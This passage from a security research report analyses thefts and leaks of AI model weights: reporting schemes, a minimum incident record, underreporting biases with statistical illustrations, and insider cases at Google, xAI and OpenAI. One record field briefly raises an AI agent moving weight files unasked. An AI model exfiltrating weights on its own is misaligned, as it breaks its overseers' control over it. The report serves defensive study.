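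The nearest AI counterpart to the IAEA's scheme is an agreement within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI, which should include attempts to steal weights. The Forum publishes no totals comparable to the IAEA's, so outsiders can't tell whether its members have ever shared a case of weight theft. Hosting companies and customers are largely absent from the Forum, although miqu leaked through a customer and the Fireworks intrusions reached models at a host. MITRE's private channel is open to a wider range of organisations, but the public has little information to judge it by either.

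A yearly public summary would be the easiest part of the IAEA's design to copy. It could give the numbers of exposures, accesses and copies, each totalled over several years, which would show whether members had anything to report without identifying anyone.

### A minimum record for a loss of weights

A record has to be short or people won't fill it in. The fields below are the fewest that would let a reader understand a loss, compare it with others and update the record. The middle column gives the entries for miqu.

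| Field | Entry for miqu | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number, linked records and date of each change | One record; last revised on the date of coding | Findings change, and two organisations may report the same loss |
| Owner of the weights, and whoever held them when they got out | Mistral; an early customer | The holder has the logs and is often not the owner |
| Model, version, number of parameters and starting model | An older Mistral model of about 70 billion parameters, retrained from Llama 2 | Shows what the taker gained beyond weights that were already public |
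| Form of the files | Whole model at lower precision, unencrypted | Separates a full model from a checkpoint, an adapter or files that nobody can open |
| Highest step on the ladder established, and highest not ruled out | Publication for both | Keeps suspected losses apart from confirmed ones |
| Evidence, with the dates and routes that the logs covered | The chief executive's confirmation; no logs made public | Lets a reader judge what "no evidence" is worth |
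| Dates of first possible access, copying, discovery and closure of the route | Discovery in late January 2024; the rest unknown | Shows how long the loss went unnoticed |
| Actor, and the actor's relationship to both owner and holder | Employee of the holder; no direct tie to the owner | Avoids counting one person as both an insider and an outsider |
| Who gave the instruction, if an AI agent moved the files | Not applicable | Separates a model used as a tool from one that acted unasked |
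| Route and method | Authorised access, then an upload to a public site | Tells other developers what to fix |
| Safeguards and marks that travelled with the copy | A watermark; refusal training unknown | Affects both the danger of the copy and the chance of tracing it |
| Other things taken | None known | Code, data or keys may matter more than the weights, and need their own records |
| Who discovered the loss | Members of the public | Shows whether the owner's own monitoring works |
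| Where the copy is, and the date of the last search | Public in January 2024; check again when coding | The answer goes out of date, and a search that found nothing is only as good as its date |
| Source of each entry, and who may read it | All public | Lets the owner share some fields with everyone and others only with investigators |

Every field must offer "unknown" and "not applicable" as separate answers, since a blank could mean either. The record should contain hashes and matrix dimensions where the owner can supply them, but never weights, working keys or details of a route that attackers could still use.

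Readers need different amounts of detail about an incident. A public version of the record could give the ladder steps, the actor's relationship to the owner, the general route and the year, without names. Other developers need more detail about the method, and soon. Only the investigators and the owner need the full evidence. Nearly everything about miqu is already public, so one version would be enough. In the Fireworks case, the owners of the incomplete models are still unnamed, and a coder would have to enter "unknown" for the model, its size, its starting point and whether anyone copied it.

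## How missing and biased reports limit the analysis

Before a loss of model weights enters the statistics, somebody has to detect the intrusion, work out that it reached the weights, and disclose it. A database then has to pick up the disclosure, and a coder has to record it correctly. If 70% of cases pass each of these five steps, the databases correctly record only about 17% of losses (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168).

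Nobody has measured these survival rates for model weights. Researchers have measured parts of the chain for ordinary cyber incidents and found that many cases are missing from the data and that these often differ from the recorded ones. Analysts can correct for some of this, but only by making assumptions they can't test against the public record.

### Detection and recognition

Most figures on detection come from companies that investigate break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers cases the Google-owned firm investigated in 2025. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days when someone noticed. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who take jobs under false identities.

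In Mandiant's investigations, victims found the first signs themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers did so in 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim 44% of the time, because they have to make contact to get paid. Someone who copies weights to run them in private has no reason to contact the victim, so the figure for espionage cases is a better comparison. Even that figure is probably too optimistic, because Mandiant can't investigate intrusions that nobody found.

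A company may also detect an intrusion without realising that model weights were stolen. According to Mandiant, intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days, while companies typically keep logs for only 90 days. A company that discovered an intrusion of average length would therefore have no logs from the first 303 days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, adds that attackers install BRICKSTORM on network devices that have little storage and can't run ordinary security software, which leaves investigators few other traces. If the intruder copied a model in the second month, the company would probably report an intrusion of unknown scope, and a search for reports of stolen weights would miss the incident.

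### Disclosure

Britain requires operators of essential services, such as hospitals and railways, to report incidents that significantly disrupt those services. For *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) sent 22 freedom-of-information requests to get figures for 2024. They found 103 reports, 30 of them about cybersecurity. The National Cyber Security Centre recorded 89 incidents that it rated "significant" or "highly significant" in the year to August 2024. Ali and Hicks infer that the reporting rules may miss around two-thirds of such incidents.

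That estimate is rough. The two periods overlap by only eight months, the NCSC also deals with organisations that the rules don't cover, and nobody matched the two sets case by case. The types of attack are more informative for weight theft. All five reportable attacks on healthcare in England were ransomware, whereas five of the 14 real attacks (36%) that CISA described in its 2024 advisories were espionage. CISA chooses which attacks to write about, so 36% isn't the true share of espionage either. But the difference makes sense, because a duty to report disruption captures attacks that stop a service, which copying weights doesn't do.

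Ali and Hicks also cite an estimate, based on comparing insurance claims with public records of incidents, that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public. The average is low mainly because of small firms, whose incidents rarely reach the news. For the largest companies, the gap between claims and public records nearly disappeared. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often incidents at a leading AI developer become public, though it may suit a small company with a customised model. It also omits incidents the victim never noticed, since nobody claims for those. For educational institutions, *Understanding Cyber Threats Against the Universities, Colleges, and Schools* (2023) cites a figure of three in ten incidents reported in 2020.

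The closest parallel to weight theft may come from the 3D-printing industry, which also keeps much of its value in files. *State of Security Awareness in the AM Industry* (2022) asked companies whether they had experienced a cyber incident related to 3D printing, when nobody had publicised a real attack of this kind. Five of the 55 who answered said yes. Asked for details, one of the five wrote "no comment", another wrote "n/a", and the rest left the field blank. Some of them may have meant ordinary malware on an office computer, so the 9% figure is unreliable. But the survey shows that an industry can have no public cases while some of its members privately report incidents.

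AI companies rarely disclose their own incidents to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases into 9,001 AI incidents and matched 1,901 of them to the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. Many of these incidents wouldn't have mattered to an investor, so the companies often had no duty to report them, and the study covers all kinds of AI harm, not just weight theft. But the public knows about the rest only because someone else reported them. A student insulted by a chatbot can go to a newspaper, but when someone copies weights, there may be no witness outside the company.

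Outsiders noticed the leaked NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu files, but an outsider who finds a leaked model may have trouble reporting it to the owner. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the vulnerability-reporting policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

#### The tilt towards sectors with disclosure laws

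*IRIS 2022* (2022), by the research firm Cyentia, counts 76 times as many publicly recorded incidents in healthcare and finance as in mining and agriculture. Hospitals and banks outnumber mines, hold far more personal data, and have long had legal duties to report its loss. When Cyentia calculated the chance that a company has at least one incident in a year, hospitality and information services ranked highest, so an analyst who ranked sectors by raw counts would have misidentified those most at risk.

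Disclosure laws also affect how many cases are recorded. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) cites research showing that recorded breaches in the US grew substantially after states began to require notification. If a law required developers to publicly report stolen or leaked weights, the number of known cases would probably rise even if thefts and leaks became no more common.

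*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) used the introduction of the state notification laws to test whether selective reporting distorts the recorded size of losses, and found no strong evidence that it does. Missing cases may therefore bias counts of incidents more than estimates of the typical loss. But the notification laws concern personal data, so the test can't show whether companies conceal their largest losses of trade secrets.

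### Databases and coders

Eling and colleagues also measured how long incidents take to reach a large commercial database run by Advisen. The median delay was 33 days from the incident to the first notice (mean 182) and 538 days from the first notice to the database entry (mean 836). The second delay is unusually long partly because Advisen's staff entered most of the older cases between 2016 and 2018.

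This delay makes recent incidents look rarer than they are. Eling and colleagues reconstructed the database as it stood in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021, and each time the most recent years seemed to show fewer malicious incidents until later entries filled the gap. After correcting for the delay, they found that malicious incidents had grown exponentially over two decades. A count of thefts and leaks of model weights made in November 2026 will probably be incomplete for 2025 and 2026. Many records also lack the date when the harm began, so Allmendinger and colleagues had to date 865 of their 1,901 incidents by the day a database listed them.

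Duplicate records, by contrast, inflate the count. Advisen creates separate records for different losses from one incident, such as direct damage and legal costs. When Eling and colleagues combined these, more than 150,000 records became 111,253 incidents. In the British data, five of the seven cyber reports from Scottish health boards concerned the same breach at a supplier, SMS-Teknik. Each board was right to report it, but an analyst counting attacks should treat the five reports as one attack.

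Other records lack a field that the analysis needs. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) had loss amounts for only 3.53% of its events. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) found 13,808 breaches over 13 years, about 1,062 a year, for which nobody had disclosed the number of personal records exposed. If all of these breaches were accidental and of the median size for accidental breaches (383 records), they exposed about 407,000 records a year. If all were malicious and of the median size for malicious breaches (3,141 records), they exposed about 3.3 million a year. The eightfold difference comes entirely from the assumption about the type of breach. In a record of weight theft, the equivalent missing field is whether the thief got all the files. Outsiders can seldom find this out because owners keep their models confidential. Bieringer and colleagues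 identify this confidentiality as an obstacle to verifying AI security incidents in general.

Coders can also disagree about particular categories even when their average agreement is high. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), two people coded incidents from the AI Incident Database and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They averaged 0.94 but reached only 0.43 for the AI recruitment category, because one coder put automated dismissals there and the other put them under supervision of staff. Coders of weight theft reports could disagree in similar ways, for example about whether someone copied the weights or only accessed them, or whether that person was an insider or a partner.

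Allmendinger and colleagues used two Claude models to code incidents. The stronger model agreed closely with a human on 100 incidents (Cohen's kappa of 0.92). Agreement between the two models on who had deployed the AI system varied from 0.66 to 0.84 across three runs. Models from one developer may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between two independent people.

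*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 incidents involving AI agents, records whether each case surfaced as an attack in the wild, a failure without an attacker, a responsibly disclosed vulnerability, or a researcher's demonstration. Readers can then see whether a rise in cases comes from more attacks or from more researchers looking. According to the registry, sorting cases this way doesn't correct the bias, and it reports no figures for agreement between coders.

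### Illustration A: no thefts in 30 lab-years

The next three calculations use invented counts. Suppose an analyst finds no confirmed theft of a leading AI developer's weights in 30 lab-years, equivalent to observing six developers for five years each. The *International AI Safety Report*'s statement about confirmed thefts is based on this kind of evidence.

If thefts happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per lab-year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−30λ). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

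e^(−30λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ 30 = 0.10 thefts per lab-year

If the true rate were above 0.10 thefts per developer per year, the data would include at least one theft more than 95% of the time. This figure is an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could be far lower or zero. The bound assumes that every theft becomes public. If only one in five does, the analyst sees thefts at a rate of 0.2λ, where λ is the true rate, and the bound rises to 0.10 ÷ 0.2 = 0.50, or an average of one theft per developer every two years.

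| Share of thefts that become public | 95% upper bound, thefts per lab-year |
|---|---|
| All | 0.10 |
| Half | 0.20 |
| One in five | 0.50 |
| One in twenty | 2.0 |

The share in the left-hand column matters far more than the arithmetic, and nobody knows it. New evidence changes the bound comparatively little. One confirmed theft in the 30 lab-years would raise it from 0.10 to about 0.16.

The bound assumes a constant theft rate, which is doubtful because defences and the value of what they protect have both changed. A year in which a developer held a modest model is therefore a poor guide to the present. If only the latest 10 lab-years resemble today's conditions, the bound is 0.30 with full disclosure and 1.5 if one theft in five becomes public. Thefts in the latest year are also the least likely to have become public. Excluding that year reduces the full 30 lab-years to 24 and raises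 the full-disclosure bound to 3 ÷ 24, or 0.125.

It is also doubtful that the observations are independent, because there are few leading developers and they may share cloud providers and contractors. In the extreme case, where a campaign would succeed against all six developers or none, the analyst has five independent observations instead of 30, and the upper bound on such campaigns is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60 a year. Attackers also adapt. If they read about a case that investigators solved and avoid the same mistakes, a smaller share of thefts will become public while the record looks more reassuring.

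### Illustration B: correcting the share of insiders

Suppose 60% of public cases involve insiders, and that an insider case is three times as likely to surface as any other. There are plausible reasons for such a difference: an employer may be able to name the culprit, and a prosecution leaves court records. The correction works on odds:

public odds = 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5
true odds = 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5
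true share = 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = about 33%

Suppose 100 cases are public and 60 of them involve insiders. If 30% of insider cases become public, there were 200 insider cases in all. If 10% of other cases become public, there were 400 of those, 40 of them public. Insiders then account for 200 of 600 cases, or a third, compared with 60% of the public cases.

The factor of three is an assumption, and even its direction is uncertain, because a company may prefer to dismiss an employee quietly, while an outside gang may post what it stole. If insider cases are a third as likely to surface as outsider cases, the true insider share is about 82%. An analyst who can't defend a particular factor should give the result for several.

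Having few cases makes this worse. If the 60% came from six cases out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share among public cases runs from about 26% to 88%. After the correction, it runs from about 11% to 71%, which is too wide to show whether insiders or outsiders are the bigger problem.

The method also fails for types of cases that almost never become public. If no theft by a particular state is publicly known, the estimate for that state stays at zero, because multiplying zero by a correction factor gives zero. The factor may also change over time, as companies monitor their staff more closely or attackers start to recruit insiders who know what triggers an alarm.

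### Illustration C: estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same idea works with incident lists. Suppose one list has 8 cases, another has 6, and 3 cases appear on both. The first list contains 3 of the second list's 6 cases, which suggests that it captures about half of everything. Its 8 cases would then be half of about 16:

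total = 8 × 6 ÷ 3 = 16

The two lists contain 11 different cases, so the estimate implies that about five more are missing from both. A standard adjustment for small samples gives a total of about 15 cases.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Lists that draw on the same press reports break this assumption. Suppose 40 losses really happened and journalists covered 16 of them. If one database includes 8 of those 16 and another independently includes 6, about 3 cases will be in both. The formula would then give an estimate of 16, missing the 24 losses that journalists didn't cover. If famous cases are also more likely to be included in both databases, the overlap will be larger and the estimate will fall further, to below 10 if 5 cases are shared.

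Incident studies often depend on the same data. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2025) relies heavily on the database of Zywave, formerly Advisen, which is also the main source for Eling and colleagues. Advisen compiled it from public sources such as company filings, court cases and breach notices. If two studies based on this database agree, that is partly because they share data.

When few cases appear in both databases, a single matching mistake can change the estimate substantially. If one database names a model's owner and the other names the company that hosted it, an analyst may not realise that both describe the same loss. Missing that match would reduce the overlap from 3 to 2 and raise the estimate to 24. Wrongly merging two separate losses would increase the overlap to 4 and lower the estimate to 12. The two lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition. A list of thefts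 and a list of exposures would share few cases even if both were complete.

Better estimates need lists with separate origins, such as press reports and insurance claims. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) reviewed about 70,000 US claims, and describes the data behind the company's yearly breach report as "a sample of convenience". Insurers could supply a comparable list for weight theft only if developers bought policies that cover it and then filed claims. A regulator's confidential reports could also serve, if someone with access to them could match the cases with those on other lists.

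### Can data this thin guide a decision?

The rate of weight theft might be anywhere from zero to one per developer every two years, and the width of that range depends on a guess. Insiders might be responsible for a tenth of cases or more than two-thirds. Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much damage to expect, because most of it may come from one or two very large losses.

Eling and colleagues give that last point some support. They found that the chance of a loss larger than x falls roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ x^ζ, where ζ (the tail index) measures how quickly very large losses become rare. When ζ is exactly 1, losses ten times as large are a tenth as common, so each tenfold range of loss sizes adds as much to the total as the range below it. When ζ is 1 or less, as in most of their estimates, the average of recorded losses never settles on a stable value, however many cases are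 added. No company can lose an infinite amount, so the fitted curve must stop holding at some size, but an average of past losses would still be a poor forecast, and a worthless one with at most a handful of weight losses on record. On this view, a security team should ignore the incident record and reason from what attackers are able to do.

Missing and biased reports prevent reliable estimates of rates, trends, shares and average losses, but many decisions don't need those estimates. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million a year and would halve the chance of a theft that would cost the developer $200 million. It pays for itself if thefts happen more often than once in 50 lab-years (2 ÷ (0.5 × 200) = 0.02). At exactly that rate, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no theft in 30 lab-years, so a record of no thefts over that period would be very weak evidence against the precaution.

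Bounds also make it easier to check alarming claims. Anyone who claims that the typical leading developer has its weights stolen every year has to assume that at most about one theft in ten becomes public. That assumption may be true, but once it is stated, others can examine it.

Case studies are useful because a single well-documented case proves that a route for theft or leakage works, even if the case is unrepresentative. The miqu leak showed that a customer's employee can leak a model, which is enough to justify checking who holds copies.

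Near misses can add to the evidence when large losses are rare. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) notes that databases that only accept losses above a minimum amount exclude smaller events that might have given warning. Similarly, the IAEA has said that nuclear operators miss a chance to learn because they don't share low-level incidents globally. An AI developer will have more open storage buckets and stray access keys than thefts, and can count these exposures. But nobody knows how often an exposure of weights leads to theft.

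A developer can also estimate its detection rate directly by simulating thefts. Mandiant recommends realistic simulated attacks to test how quickly a security team responds. If testers copied a dummy weight file 20 times and the security team caught 4 of the attempts, the estimated detection rate would be about 20%, with a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 44%. This would be better evidence than a guess, although real attackers may be quieter than testers and the exercise wouldn't measure whether the company would tell anyone about a theft it detected.

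### Wording the findings

The table gives wording that the evidence can support, using the three illustrations where they apply.

| Evidence | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| Public files match a closed model | "Outsiders obtained this model's weights" | "Weight theft is common" |
| A search finds no confirmed theft | "These sources, searched on this date, contain no confirmed theft" | "No thefts have occurred" |
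| No thefts in 30 lab-years | "If at least one theft in five becomes public, the 95% upper bound is 0.50 per lab-year" | "The rate is 0.10 a year" |
| Six of ten public cases involve insiders | "Six of the ten public cases involved insiders" | "Insiders cause 60% of thefts" |
| Databases hold more cases for this year than last | "Recorded cases rose" | "Theft is increasing" |
| Two press-based lists point to 16 cases | "The press probably covered about 16 cases" | "There have been 16 losses" |

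A count of verified cases, with duplicates removed, is a minimum for the true number. With fewer than about 20 cases, it is better to report counts without percentages, which look more precise than they are. Any correction factor should appear in the same sentence as the result, because readers will quote the result without the footnote. The analyst should also state which step on the ladder of events each count refers to.

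Findings need more cautious wording when they depend on fields that coders disagree on. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) does this well. Its coders independently classified 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children, and their agreement on how the AI systems had failed was below the usual threshold of 0.80, so the paper treats every finding that depends on those codes as provisional.

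For the first illustration, a complete finding might read: "A search of four public databases on 10 November 2026 found no confirmed theft of weights from six leading developers between 2021 and 2025. If the rate of theft was constant and at least one theft in five becomes public, the rate was below 0.50 per developer per year (95% bound). The evidence does not rule out a rate of zero. Reports for 2025 are probably incomplete, so the search should be repeated in 2027."

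## What the records show about insiders

Nobody has publicly shown that a leading AI developer's own employee copied its model weights. The court cases about AI insiders concern documents, source code and recorded conversations. In cases such as LLaMA and miqu, the insiders who probably leaked the weights belonged to other organisations that had received the files legitimately. Yet in studies of other kinds of theft, the share of cases attributed to insiders ranges from about a tenth to 100%. The figures vary partly because researchers define insiders differently and partly because they draw their cases from different sources.

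### Malicious, recruited, careless and deceived insiders

A malicious insider decides to take something without outside prompting, often for a new job or out of resentment. A recruited insider acts for an outsider who has offered money or friendship, or made threats. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint describes a scenario from OpenAI's staff training, in which a spy with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. The article also mentions Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee who received 42 months in prison for spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on data about the kingdom's critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

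A careless insider exposes something by mistake, like the xAI employee who left a working access key in a public code repository in 2025. A deceived insider hands over a password or runs a malicious program because they believe the request is genuine.

Different kinds of insider can leave the same traces. If an engineer's account reads every file of a model at 2 a.m., the engineer may be stealing it, or an intruder may be using the engineer's password. Investigators need to find out where the login came from, whether the engineer was at the computer, and what messages the engineer received beforehand. The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases don't fit any of the four descriptions well, because they deceived the company before it gave them any access.

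The number of insider cases also depends on whose staff count as insiders. The table uses the four weight incidents described earlier: NovelAI, LLaMA, miqu and Fireworks AI.

| Who counts as an insider | Incidents that qualify |
|---|---|
| The developer's or host's own staff | None known |
| Suppliers' staff as well | None known |
| Licensees and approved recipients as well | Two of four: miqu, and probably LLaMA |
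| Anyone whose credentials an intruder used as well | Three of four: Fireworks too |

The last definition is too broad for most purposes, since a large share of all intrusions involve someone's credentials. Excluding licensees would be a worse mistake, because it would remove the only cases in which authorised people probably released weights.

In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams review seven insider cases at nuclear and radiological sites, two of which involved temporary contractors. A study limited to permanent staff would have missed one of these contractors, David Learned Dale, who worked for a subcontractor at a General Electric plant in North Carolina and stole uranium oxide a few months before his job was due to end.

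### What the broad figures measure

Verizon's 2024 breach report covered 10,626 confirmed breaches, mostly from November 2022 to October 2023. It attributed 35% of them to internal actors, up from about 20% the year before. The share rose because Verizon added data from bodies that collect compulsory breach notices, which include many mistakes such as emails sent to the wrong person. Errors accounted for 73% of the internal cases, so insiders did something other than make a mistake in about 9% of all breaches (0.35 × 0.27). Verizon counts business partners separately, so this figure excludes cases like miqu.

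In 2011, researchers at CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, published a model of how insiders tend to steal intellectual property, based on 48 American cases. They chose only insider cases, so the study can't show how common insider theft is. Some insiders acted mainly alone and took work they felt entitled to, often because they had helped to create it. Others led a group and recruited colleagues to collect material for a new business or a foreign organisation.

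CERT also found that more than half of the insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within a month of leaving. It therefore proposed an alert for when an employee whose account is due to close within 30 days sends a large message outside the company. But the cases came largely from prosecutions, so they over-represent people careless enough to get caught. An insider who stays in the job and copies files slowly is less likely to appear in the sample.

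Insider shares are highest in civil lawsuits. David Almeling and colleagues examined 394 federal trade-secret rulings from 1950 to 2008 and found that the alleged thief was an employee or business partner in over 85% of them. An owner can't sue without naming a defendant, and a former employee who has joined a competitor is much easier to name than an overseas intruder.

Criminal prosecutions depend on the government's choices as well. The law professor Andrew Kim studied 190 cases under the US Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2020, involving 276 defendants, for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation. The alleged beneficiary was Chinese in 46% of the charges and American in 42%. The study shows whom prosecutors charged and on whose behalf they said the defendants acted, but it can't show who steals most because thieves who aren't found can't be charged.

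### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* dates his uploads of confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors have variously cited more than 500 files, more than 1,000 files and more than 2,000 pages. The 2024 indictment alleged that he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection.

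The stolen documents described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them, a networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors did not mention model weights when they described the documents. The information could have helped a competitor build a system for training its own models, but it would not have allowed anyone to run Google's models.

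Google found the main theft late. According to the indictment, it noticed a separate upload in early December 2023 and accepted Ding's signed assurance that he had deleted the files. It searched his earlier activity only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's Google identity card to make him seem to be at the office while he was in China.

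His uploads ended about eight months before he left, so an alert limited to a departing employee's last 30 days would have missed most of the theft. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving, but they were already in his personal account, so stopping the download would not have returned them to Google's sole control.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would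 benefit the Chinese government. Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, which prosecutors had used at trial, dated from late 2023, after the uploads.

The trade-secret convictions remained. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, calling the theft systematic and brazen. The standard range was zero to six months, and Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*), but this does not restore the espionage convictions.

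### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, in August 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July, the day he received the proceeds of his second sale of company shares. The two sales brought him about $7 million. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI also alleges that he deleted his browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed the files before uploading them. If this account is accurate, the timing fits the pattern CERT found.

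xAI says that Li admitted the theft in a handwritten document and in meetings, with his lawyer present. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI says he later handed over devices and let the company search them, but had already changed the password of an account that held downloaded secrets. These are the claims of the company suing him. A written admission would be strong evidence, though a court would still have to consider what it covered and how xAI obtained it.

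The public record contains little of Li's own account. At a hearing on 2 September 2025, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order but warned that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Accepting such an order isn't an admission, because the order is meant to prevent harm until the court can hear the evidence.

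xAI lists model weights among the things its trade secrets protect, but the accounts of what Li allegedly took refer to source code. Developers usually store weights separately, since code repositories handle such large files badly. A copy of the "entire code base", as Bloomberg Law puts it, would therefore probably not include the weights of xAI's Grok models. An investigator would still want to check whether his account had read them.

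xAI separately sued OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), the company's lawyers argued that Li had never worked there and that xAI had not alleged any transfer of source code to OpenAI. They described a cloud link that a recruiter had sent him as a portal for employment paperwork. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 and barred xAI from filing it again, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he disclosed any in a presentation. The ruling leaves open whether Li copied the files for himself.

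The Wall Street Journal article in Mint from October 2026 misreports both cases. It describes Ding as convicted of giving the material to China, but the judge had overturned the espionage counts two months earlier. It also mentions xAI's suit against an engineer "who went to OpenAI", although Li never started there. Anyone coding the cases from this article would record China as the recipient, which no court has established, and OpenAI as Li's employer.

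### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

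AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) sets out the allegations. The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, but cameras elsewhere recorded Alfozan near the room, which he was not authorised to use, nearly a dozen times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. Staff also opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder.

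OpenAI said on 13 October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The company had been investigating for only two weeks, and readers can't judge the statement properly without knowing which logs it checked. A hidden recorder suggests that the person who planted it was after conversations. A recording of researchers discussing a training method could reveal algorithmic insights without anyone opening a file, so file access logs would not show the leak.

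The government's claims about Saudi Arabia have weakened since the arrest. In October prosecutors called Alfozan a danger to national security and said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for an AI project, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. Prosecutors also pointed to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for him and his family. His lawyers replied that his wife had to leave because her work authorisation had ended, that he was about to start parental leave, and that the suspicious devices in his home monitored heat, water and the cat's litter box. Judge Alex Tse refused bail, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the whole bond.

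In November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The week before, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the hearing, however, they said they had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements could be true, since an engineer may have confidential material on a computer without having stolen it. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) adds that he allegedly uploaded some recordings to Dropbox and used AI to transcribe them.

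Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. Until then, a careful record would list the actor as alleged and both the motive and any recipient as unknown. The incident doesn't reach any step on the ladder for weights.

### From nuclear stores to networked files

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The remaining thefts were of bulk material that no one noticed was missing, and Bunn and Sagan conclude that there is every reason to believe insiders were responsible for those too.

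This is a reasonable inference for a guarded building, because someone has to be inside to remove the material, and a stranger would attract attention. Leonid Smirnov, one of the insiders Camp and Williams studied, had authorised access to highly enriched uranium at a Russian facility. He took small amounts while his colleagues were out of the room, hoping to buy a new stove and refrigerator with the proceeds.

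The finding doesn't apply to files that someone can reach through a network. For example, nothing public suggests that an employee helped the intruder who took NovelAI's models. Bunn and Sagan's inference about unexplained cases doesn't apply to such files either. An undetected loss of uranium suggests that an insider took it, but outsiders can go unnoticed on a company's network for months, as in Mandiant's BRICKSTORM cases.

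The comparison improves as a developer isolates its weights. If no network route leads to the files, a thief needs someone who can enter the room or approve a transfer. Better security can therefore raise the share of thefts that involve insiders while reducing theft overall. Suppose outsiders would have committed eight thefts and insiders two, and new network controls stop seven of the eight. The insider share rises from 20% to 67%, although the total falls from ten thefts to three. A developer that looked only at the percentage might wrongly conclude that insider theft had increased.

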